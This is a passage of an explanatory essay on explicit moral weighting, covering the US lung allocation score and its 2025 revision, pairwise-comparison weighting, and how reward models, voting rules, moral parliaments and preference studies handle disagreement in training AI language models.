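The formula implies trade-offs that few people would state aloud. Points for survival rise linearly from 0 to 25 over 1,826 days, so each point is worth about 73 days. Being under 18 therefore counts the same as four years of expected life after the transplant, and having donated an organ counts the same as one year.

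The ratings contain moral judgements too. OPTN rates urgency on a curve, so each day counts for more when a candidate has few left. By its formula, a day's difference counts almost 14 times as much for a candidate who would live 4 days without a transplant as for one who would live 300. Miller and Alcorn say a straight line would have been right if the aim were to maximize days of life, but that this part of the score is meant to give people a fair chance of a transplant before they die.

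OPTN calculates the score to four decimal places, which makes ties rare. Someone with 40.0001 points comes before someone with 40.0000, although nobody can predict survival that precisely. The official might have called such candidates incomparable and drawn lots. OPTN's formula doesn't allow this, but doctors can ask a review board to change a candidate's points for anything except placement efficiency.

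### Where the weights came from

OPTN began by asking what weights the old rules implied. In *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy*, Stewart, Wood and colleagues (2021) found weights that roughly reproduced the old rankings. OPTN then asked people what the weights should be. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs Summer 2020 Prioritization Exercise* (Alcorn, 2020) reports the answers of 196 participants, of whom 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were patients. OPTN's lung committee did the same exercise, and OPTN (2021) published its final results.

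| Attribute | Old rules, % | Participants, % | Lung committee, % | Score in 2023, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 7 | 18 | 29 | 25 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 13 | 25 |
| Hard to match | 5 | 18 | 17 | 15 |
| Age | 4 | 22 | 31 | 20 |
| Past living donor | none | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Nearness and efficiency | 81 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The old rules gave by far the most weight to nearness, which the participants and the committee both thought should count for little. For lungs from adult donors, the old weight on age favoured adults over children. Inferring a body's values from its behaviour can therefore mislead an observer. Someone who assumed that OPTN was rational would have concluded that it cared mostly about distance, but its committee considered that emphasis a fault in the rules.

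The 81% figure, however, comes from comparing a candidate at the donor's hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over ordinary distances, nearness still had the most weight, but Alcorn notes that the figure was far below 81%. A weight means little until we know the scale it multiplies, much as equal weights in Harsanyi's theorem mean nothing until someone fixes the units of each member's utility.

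### Pairwise comparisons and the consistency ratio

Participants in the exercise compared the attributes two at a time. For example, they said which was more important, treating the sickest candidate first or favouring those likely to survive at least a year. They then rated how much more important it was, from 1 (equal importance) to 9 (extreme importance). The mathematician Thomas Saaty developed this method, called the analytic hierarchy process, in the 1970s.

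Suppose the kidney official uses it. She says that urgency is 3 times as important as survival, and that survival is 3 times as important as youth. To be consistent, she should also say that urgency is 9 times as important as youth. Saaty measured how far a person's answers depart from this standard. For $n$ attributes, his consistency ratio is

$$\frac{\lambda - n}{(n-1)\,r},$$

where $\lambda$ is the largest eigenvalue of the table of answers, a number that equals $n$ when the answers fit together perfectly and is larger otherwise. The constant $r$ is the average value of $(\lambda - n)/(n-1)$ for random answers, about 0.58 for three attributes. So a ratio of 0 means perfect consistency, and a ratio of 1 is typical of someone answering at random. Saaty advised people to reconsider their answers if the ratio was above 0.1.

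With three attributes, $\lambda = 1 + t + 1/t$, where $t^3$ is the stated third comparison divided by the value that the other two imply. If the official says that urgency is only 3 times as important as youth, then $t = \sqrt[3]{3/9} \approx 0.69$ and $\lambda \approx 3.14$. Her ratio is about 0.12, slightly above Saaty's limit. If she says that youth is 3 times as important as urgency, her answers form a cycle, with $t = \tfrac13$ and $\lambda \approx 4.33$. Her ratio is then about 1.15, so her answers are less consistent than random answers are on average.

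The method still produces weights from the cycle. Each attribute beats one of the other two and loses to the other by the same margin, so each gets a weight of one third. These weights look reasonable and would give every candidate a definite score. Someone who saw only the weights couldn't tell the official from a person who had carefully decided that all three attributes were equally important. So it matters a great deal whether the people running such an exercise check the ratio and ask participants to reconsider.

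A low ratio doesn't show that the answers are right, or that the person would repeat them. Alcorn found that participants spent an average of eight minutes on the exercise. People often change their minds about hard kidney comparisons within days, so some of these participants would probably have given different answers a week later.

The usual way to combine several people's answers is to multiply their ratios together and take a root. If each person is consistent, the result is too. This procedure can't produce a majority cycle, because it uses the strength of people's preferences as well as their order. But it relies on "extreme importance" meaning the same to everyone, and it can make sharp disagreement look like moderation. When participants compared urgency with survival, some patients and some hospital professionals gave extreme answers on each side, but the averages leaned only moderately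 one way or the other.

OPTN also had to decide how much each participant counted, a choice that the exercise itself couldn't justify. Transplant professionals were the largest group, so a simple average would have favoured their views. The figures in the table instead give six groups equal weight, which gives small groups more influence. One of these is the staff of the organisations that collect organs. They ranked having been a living donor as the most important attribute, while every other group ranked it last or second to last.

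### From the answers to the policy

The lung committee's members met to discuss their differences and how much of one attribute they would exchange for another, and then did the exercise a second time (OPTN 2020). Rather than simply adopt the participants' weights, the committee next had researchers simulate several sets of weights.

The old lung score had given urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant. Every group of participants wanted survival to count for more than that, and members of the general public nearly reversed the proportions. With placement efficiency at 10%, the simulations predicted:

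| Weights | Deaths on the waiting list | Died within two years of transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 23.4% |
| Urgency and survival equal | 260 | 23.4% |
| Urgency twice survival | 231 | 23.7% |

The committee chose equal weights. Compared with a double weight on urgency, this meant accepting 29 more predicted deaths on the waiting list in exchange for a slightly better chance of surviving after a transplant. One can reasonably disagree with the choice, but the committee knew roughly what its consequences would be.

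Participants also helped change what the score measured. The exercise had asked about one-year survival, and several people commented that this was too short, since nobody goes through a lung transplant to gain one year. The committee switched to five years after checking that it could predict survival over that period about as reliably, and Miller and Alcorn mention the comments as one reason. OPTN did something like what Rawls described when it put a definite principle to people, found that they rejected it on reflection, and revised it.

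### Revisions since 2023

Early results were good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation*, a review of studies of the new score, reports that more people received transplants and fewer died waiting, with no loss of short-term survival. Short candidates and women also seem to have better access. But people with blood type O are still at a disadvantage, because they can safely accept lungs only from type O donors, whose lungs can also go to candidates of every other type.

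OPTN had already changed the points for blood type in September 2023, six months after the score came into use. Type O candidates now get the full points, while type A candidates get about 6% of them. In October 2025 the lung committee planned to go further, according to a meeting summary (OPTN, 2025). The old rules also disadvantaged some groups, but under the new ones OPTN could find the part of the formula responsible and adjust it.

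By then, however, the federal agency that oversees OPTN had found that organisations that place organs were increasingly ignoring the ranking and giving lungs to candidates further down the list. Halpern, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant*, found that this practice was growing and tended to put medically complex lungs into less urgent patients. Some of these departures may have saved lungs that would otherwise have been wasted. Writing a ranking down doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow it, but it does let observers count how often people depart from it.

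OPTN's Board told the committee to deal with this problem before changing the points for blood type. On 20 November 2025, OPTN used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10 to 15 and reduce the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) explains that shorter journeys should make lungs easier to place and so reduce departures from the ranking. The change took effect on 7 May 2026 and will expire after a year unless the Board adopts or replaces it.

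The Board raised the weight by half in this revision, but its new scale for distance made a bigger difference. The scale falls steeply between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. Suppose two candidates differ only in that one is in a hospital 100 nautical miles from the donor and the other is 1,000 nautical miles away. By OPTN's formulas, the nearer candidate used to lead by about 1.7 points, which the other could make up with four more months of expected life after the transplant. The lead is now about 9.5 points, more than five times as large, and making it up takes two more years of expected life.

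Patients' groups and many doctors objected. The Lung Transplant Foundation's *Protect Fair Lung Transplant Allocation* says the Board acted against the lung committee's unanimous opposition. The minutes in OPTN (2025) record that the committee unanimously expressed discomfort with changing the system at that time, but then voted nine to none, with three abstentions, for this version if the Board insisted on acting at once.

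Commenters on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* disagreed about giving more weight to nearness. Directors of lung programmes in California and Washington wrote that the change brought back the emphasis on geography that the 2023 score was meant to reduce. Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, first objected and then partly changed his mind. He pointed out that the medical attributes keep the same importance relative to one another, so being under 18 still counts for as much as four years of survival. He also thought the change might reduce the incentive to keep candidates waiting until they were extremely ill.

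The two sides disagree about which values OPTN's formula should reflect and who should decide, but neither has accused it of being inconsistent. Changing a scale can reorder candidates as much as changing a weight can, so whoever controls the scales has a power similar to that of a speaker who controls the order of votes. The difference is that anyone with the published formulas can calculate how the Board's decision affects a patient 1,000 miles away.

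## Explicit moral preferences in artificial agents

OPTN lets doctors ask a review board to change a candidate's points when the lung score seems wrong. People who train artificial agents have less room for exceptions, because one of the most common training methods requires a number for every answer an agent gives. The method makes answers with high numbers more likely and those with low numbers less likely. If the designers think neither of two answers is morally better, they must still give one a higher number or give both the same number, so they can't leave the pair unranked.

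Designers rarely choose these numbers by hand. A language model, a program that writes text in response to requests, can produce far too many answers for anyone to score. So designers pay annotators to compare pairs of answers, then fit a second program, the reward model, to their choices. The reward model can give every answer a number, including answers no annotator saw, but nobody has written down the moral view that the numbers reflect.

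### Fitting one reward to people who disagree

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what happens to disagreement along this route. The usual starting point is the Bradley-Terry model. If $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$, the model assumes that

$$\text{probability that an annotator prefers } y \text{ to } y' = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

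The fitting procedure looks for the rewards that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

The kidney researchers used the same formula for one person at a time, and its randomness represented that person's wavering between two patients. When designers apply it to many annotators, the formula represents their disagreements as random errors in applying a standard they all share. That assumption is reasonable when annotators are checking arithmetic, but much less so when they disagree about who should get a kidney.

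Suppose a hospital asks a language model how to allocate kidneys. One possible answer recommends W (longest wait first), another L (most years of life gained) and another S (sickest first). Three annotators compare every pair, and each has the same ranking as a different kidney bloc in parliament. Two of the three therefore prefer W to L, two prefer L to S, and two prefer S to W, the same majority cycle as in parliament.

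To see what the Bradley-Terry model does with it, start with equal rewards and raise W's by some amount $d$. W took part in six comparisons, of which it won three and lost three. Raising its reward makes the three wins more probable and the three losses less probable. Each win and loss together now have the probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}} \times \frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

which is greatest when $d = 0$. So raising or lowering W alone makes the fit worse. The same is true of L and S, and because the fitting problem has only one lowest point, apart from adding a constant to every reward, equal rewards are the best fit.

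The reward model therefore predicts that annotators will split evenly over every pair, when they actually split two to one over each of the three pairs. It would give the same rewards if the annotators had no opinion and tossed coins, so the rewards alone can't distinguish this three-way disagreement from indifference.

The tie also affects what the trained model says. Designers usually penalise a model for moving too far from how it wrote before this stage of training. Under ideal conditions, the trained model gives each answer with a probability proportional to

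$$(\text{its earlier probability}) \times e^{\beta r(y)},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly the designers push towards high rewards. If the three rewards are equal, the last factor is the same for each answer and cancels out. A model that recommended L 80% of the time before training will go on doing so, perhaps because the text it learned from happened to favour that policy.

### The voting rule inside the reward

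The tie is one case of a general result. Halpern and colleagues explain that if each answer can have any reward and the designers know how the whole population would choose, the fitted rewards rank the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score here is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative. Designers who fit a reward this way are using something close to a voting rule, even if they didn't intend to.

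The rule favours answers that few people dislike. Suppose 51 of 100 annotators rank the policies L, W, S and the other 49 rank them W, S, L. L wins 51% of its comparisons, but W wins 74.5% because everybody prefers it to S. The reward model ranks W first, although a majority prefers L to both W and S. A defender could call W a fair compromise, while a critic could say the rule favours bland answers over ones that some people strongly support.

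Many developers first replace the annotators' individual choices with the majority's choice on each pair. An engineer might do this to remove noise, but it changes the voting rule. L now wins both of its comparisons and comes first, so this step can determine which kidney policy a model recommends.

Rewards can also depend on how many times the same idea appears. Suppose the three annotators in the cycle are also shown a paraphrase of the answer that recommends L, and they pick each version half the time when they compare the two. W usually beats both versions of L, and both usually beat S. The best-fitting rewards are then about 0.17 for W, 0 for both versions of L, and −0.17 for S. The reward model now predicts that 58% of annotators prefer W to S, although only one in three does. This is a practical problem because language models often produce paraphrases. One remedy is to give less weight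 to answers that closely resemble others, but that requires a definition of resemblance.

Real reward models are more constrained than this because they score an answer by its features, so a change that improves the fit for one pair of answers affects many others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that, when a reward model adds up weighted features, the best overall fit can rank one answer above another even though every annotator prefers the second. This happens when misranking that pair allows a better fit to other comparisons that have more influence on the total. The model can therefore violate even the weak Pareto condition, which Arrow and Harsanyi both treated as a minimum.

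### Choosing a lottery over answers

Designers could instead keep the majorities and let the model choose at random. For two answers $y$ and $y'$, let the margin $M(y,y')$ be the share of annotators who prefer $y$ minus the share who prefer $y'$. In the cycle, W's margin over L is $\tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, and its margin over S is $-\tfrac13$. A lottery $p$ over answers is a maximal lottery if, for every other lottery $q$,

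$$\sum_{y,y'} p(y)\,q(y')\,M(y,y') \ \ge\ 0.$$

In other words, if we draw one answer from each lottery, then on average at least as many annotators prefer the answer from $p$.

In the cycle, the maximal lottery gives each policy a probability of one third. Against an opponent that always answers W, it ties when it draws W, loses by a third when it draws L and wins by a third when it draws S, so it breaks even. The same holds against L and S. If it gave W a probability of a half and the other two a quarter each, an opponent that always answered S would have an average margin of

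$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac13 - \tfrac14 \times \tfrac13 = \tfrac1{12}$$

over it. A player who chose rock too often in rock, paper, scissors would have the same problem.

A maximal lottery handles exact copies better than a fitted reward does. If we list L twice, the two copies share a third between them, and W and S keep their thirds. Near-copies can still change the lottery. Halpern and colleagues also compare how much annotators can lose under each method because their choices don't show how strongly they feel. When annotators reliably choose the answers they like more, the worst-case loss from a fitted reward is at least about twice the loss from a maximal lottery, and no method that uses one comparison from each person can do much better than the lottery. Researchers have used maximal lotteries as the basis for Nash learning from human feedback, a training method in which a model learns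 by competing against versions of itself.

A lottery is harder to defend as a moral view. Tossing a coin between Ann and Ben seems fair because both have a claim to the kidney. Here the model would choose at random among three accounts of what makes a claim strong, and a hospital that asked twice could get two incompatible policies. A lottery also doesn't always reflect disagreement. With the 51 annotators who put L first and the 49 who put it last, L beats every alternative, so the maximal lottery always recommends L and the minority has no influence.

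### A parliament inside one agent

Disagreement can also arise within one agent that is unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, propose that such an agent imagine a parliament in which each theory gets delegates in proportion to how probable the agent thinks it is. The delegates bargain and then vote.

In Newberry and Ord's example, Kira is choosing dinner. She gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare matters, which favours the pork pie because she would enjoy it most. Another 30% goes to a view that also counts pigs but not clams and favours linguine with clams, and 10% to a view that counts all animals and favours lentil curry. The remaining 20% goes to a rule against eating pork, which allows either the linguine or the curry. If she follows her most probable theory, she eats the pie. If she picks the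 dish that is most likely to be permissible, she eats the linguine. Newberry and Ord think her delegates would settle on the curry, since none of them strongly objects to it.

The delegates have a reason to compromise because Newberry and Ord let chance choose the deciding vote. An option with 30% of the votes has a 30% chance of winning. Suppose the kidney official gives a 60% credence to a theory that values years of life and 40% to one that values urgency. She is considering L, S and a mixed policy M:

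| Policy | Score by the years-of-life theory | Score by the urgency theory |
|---|---|---|
| L | 10 | 0 |
| S | 0 | 10 |
| M | 6.5 | 4.5 |

If all the delegates vote for their favourite, L has a 60% chance and S a 40% chance. The two groups can then expect scores of 6 and 4 by their own theories. M gives them 6.5 and 4.5, so everybody has a reason to vote for it. Under ordinary majority rule, the 60 delegates for years of life could pass L without negotiating with the others.

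The official could instead multiply each score by her credence in the theory and add the results, as in an expected utility calculation. L would get 6, M 5.7 and S 4, so she would choose L. This method also requires both theories to use the same unit. If someone multiplied the urgency theory's scores by 1,000, S would win. The parliament would still choose M, because no delegate compares one theory's scores with another's.

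If chance decides, a policy that almost nobody supports could win. Newberry and Ord therefore have the delegates bargain as if chance will decide, while the option with the most votes wins. They acknowledge that members of a real parliament would discover the deception, but imaginary delegates believe whatever we stipulate. This solution may not work for an artificial agent whose delegates are programs that learn from experience, since they could learn that the lottery never takes place.

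A utility function may not be able to represent a moral parliament's preferences. Newberry and Ord concede that three equally probable theories can produce a majority cycle when the agent faces the options two at a time. The problem disappears if the delegates settle every decision of the agent's life in a single bargain, but nobody could work out what they would agree to.

### Voting among theories in a trained agent

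Ecoffet and Lehman (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, built small agents of this kind. They wrote each moral theory as a reward function and gave it a credence. The agents moved around a simple grid containing versions of the trolley problem. In one version, an agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it towards two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger number. With ten people on the main track, the theories' scores are:

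| Action | Utilitarian theory | Theory based on duties |
|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 |
| Divert the trolley | −2 | −1 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 |

The first theory counts everyone harmed, and the second counts only harm the agent causes, with pushing as the worst kind. Diverting the trolley scores close to the best option under both theories, though it is not the best under either.

Ecoffet and Lehman's first method, Nash voting, gives each theory a learning program with a budget of votes to use for or against any action. Apart from minor glitches in training, the agent never chose to divert the trolley. Each program learned to put its whole budget on its favourite action, so the agent took the action favoured by the theory with the higher credence. The agent did sometimes compromise when they trained the programs without information about which theory they would face, so it had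 failed to compromise before partly because the programs had that information.

Their second method, variance voting, leaves no room for tactics. The agent puts each theory's scores on a common scale and chooses the action $a$ that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(a)-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the credence in theory $i$, $Q_i(a)$ is the total score the theory expects if the agent does $a$, $\mu_i$ is the average over the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely the scores vary. Ecoffet and Lehman found that this agent diverted the trolley whenever the two credences were fairly similar. They averaged the variation over all the situations the agent met. If we use only the table, the agent diverts the trolley when its credence in the utilitarian theory is between about 23% and 88%.

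Variance voting has a different flaw, which is that an option the agent never takes can affect its other choices. In another experiment, the agent could divert the trolley towards one person or let it hit several, and it could also press a button that caused a disaster. The utilitarian theory scored the disaster at −300 and the other theory scored it at −10. The agent never pressed the button, but having it available made the agent less willing to divert the trolley. The disaster spreads out the utilitarian scores far more than the other theory's, so the utilitarian difference between one death and several counts for less once the scores are rescaled.

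To measure this effect, we again use only the scores for a single choice, with ten people on the main track. Without the button, the agent diverts the trolley if its credence in the utilitarian theory is above 50%. With the button, its credence must be above about 77%. An agent with a credence of 60% would therefore save nine more lives if the button didn't exist than if it existed but nobody pressed it. Nash voting did not have this problem in the experiment. Ecoffet and Lehman don't recommend one method for every purpose, because they think impossibility results like Arrow's mean that designers must choose which flaw to accept.

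These agents still depend on numbers that somebody chose. A theory of duties does not imply that pushing a man is four times as bad as diverting a trolley towards two people. An official with an absolute duty would object to any finite number, because a finite number lets the agent weigh the duty against harm to others.

### The case against a single function

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) argues that systems that make high-stakes decisions about human lives shouldn't have a strict utility function. He starts from theorems in population ethics, the study of how to compare the value of outcomes that differ in who exists and how well they live. These theorems appear to show that any formal ranking of such outcomes will violate some strong moral intuition. He extends his warning to rigidly rule-based bureaucracies, which would include a transplant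 system that never allowed exceptions to its score.

Eckersley recommends uncertain objectives instead, and proves lower bounds on how much uncertainty the impossibility results imply. The official's three circular judgements illustrate such a bound. Suppose she spreads her credence over complete rankings of W, L and S without ties. Every such ranking contradicts at least one of the judgements that W is better than L, L than S, and S than W. The probabilities that each judgement is wrong must therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one judgement has a probability of a third or more of being wrong, and she can be at most two-thirds confident in it.

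Admitting this uncertainty is more honest than picking a ranking and forgetting the objection to it, but the official still has to act. If she gives each ranking a utility function and chooses the option with the highest average utility, she is again maximising a single function. Her uncertainty changes what she does only if it leads her to do something else, such as asking a colleague or avoiding decisions she can't reverse.

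Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that designers should instead aim directly at standards for how an artificial agent should behave, with a different standard for each role it plays. They accept single rewards for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade quality against cost. They also point out that annotators mostly apply a standard for a good assistant already, judging whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than reporting what they want. A good assistant, for instance, would recognise that some options are hard to compare, and would help a person choose without pretending to know which is best.

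Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that the people an agent affects negotiate its standards, and a majority wouldn't always prevail. If most users want a model that writes stories copied from published books, for example, the copyright holders might still have a veto. When people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest using the norms those people would hypothetically accept, or letting each group run its own agent if this does little harm to others. They also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

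That expectation is plausible for a personal assistant. Allocating kidneys is a harder case because giving one to a patient makes another wait longer, so groups with different moral views can't each run their own system. People might agree that nobody should buy a place in the queue. Someone would still have to choose between a patient who would gain more years of life and one who is sicker, and a norm that settled every such choice would amount to a ranking.

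### Who chooses the rule

Baum and Slavkovik (2025) argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that a designer who tries to stay neutral by deferring to other people's preferences still makes a moral decision. The designer has to choose whose preferences count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

The choice of a rule for combining considerations matters just as much. Baum and Slavkovik imagine a system that decides whether to remove the war photograph known as "Napalm Girl" from a social media site. Removing it avoids showing a naked child but suppresses a historical document. Leaving it up preserves the document and keeps a public domain image available, but shows a naked child. Given the same facts and values, a system that counts favourable considerations leaves the photograph up, by two to one, while a system that forbids any action with an unfavourable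 consideration can neither remove it nor leave it up.

In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) want the public to have a say in such choices, which a few people usually make now. They identify decisions throughout development that affected people might help make, including whether to build a system, what data to use, how to label it and what to reward. Since different groups may deserve different weights at each stage, they propose deciding the weights democratically too, perhaps through a council advised by experts.

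That council would need its own voting rule, and its members could disagree about which one to use. No procedure can justify every choice that went into it. Parliaments face the same regress and stop it with a constitution that most people accept for now. Designers of artificial agents could follow public bodies in making their weights known. People outside OPTN knew its formula, so they could object to a particular number and sometimes get it changed. A reward model with billions of fitted parameters has no comparable list of weights to argue about.

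### Whether language models already have consistent preferences

A language model may acquire a moral ranking even if its designers never write one down. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tests for this by asking models to choose between outcomes in many scenarios and checking whether one utility function fits the choices. It reports that a utility function can represent the models' stated preferences, and that these preferences become more coherent as models become more capable. It warns against putting off the question of which values an artificial agent should have, since models may already have some that nobody chose.

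A more recent paper, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), repeats the procedure with seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. The experimenters fitted a utility function to some of each model's choices and used it to predict the rest. They did this separately for outcomes about religions, animals, countries and policies:

| Outcomes | Average share of choices predicted correctly |
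|---|---|
| Religions | 98.6% |
| Animals | 93.7% |
| Countries | 93.4% |
| Policies | 92.1% |

The lowest predictive accuracy for any model was 88.9%, compared with 50% for a coin toss, and the models also passed checks for transitivity. So a single ranking describes each model's choices within a subject very well. The models' averages ranged only from 93.4% to 95.6%, which makes it hard to tell whether more capable models are more consistent.

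This is evidence of a consistent pattern, but it doesn't show that the model has a moral utility function. A model that prefers one policy to another hasn't necessarily judged it more right, just as the official's wish to save her brother isn't a moral judgement. Consistency is also easier to achieve when most comparisons are easy, as in the kidney experiments with people. Accuracy was lowest for the policy outcomes, where trade-offs are perhaps hardest.

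A model could also have consistent preferences when asked one way and reverse them when asked another, as Lemli and Landy's students did. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes a test for such reversals, including reversals of moral preferences. One item is Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem with smaller numbers, in versions that describe the certain outcome differently. Predicting held-out answers to a fixed form of question can't detect such a reversal, because the same wording influences both the held-out answers and those used for fitting.

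The largest doubt is whether the fitted rankings influence what models do. The 2026 experimenters used the rankings in tests of behaviour, and subtitled their paper "A Utility-Behavior Gap in Large Language Models". In the most demanding sense, an agent has a preference only if a ranking inside it helps to produce its choices. A model can answer thousands of questions as if it ranked L above S even if that ranking has little influence on how it carries out a task. A hospital that wanted to know a model's priorities would therefore need to check which patients the model selects, as well as which policy it says is better.
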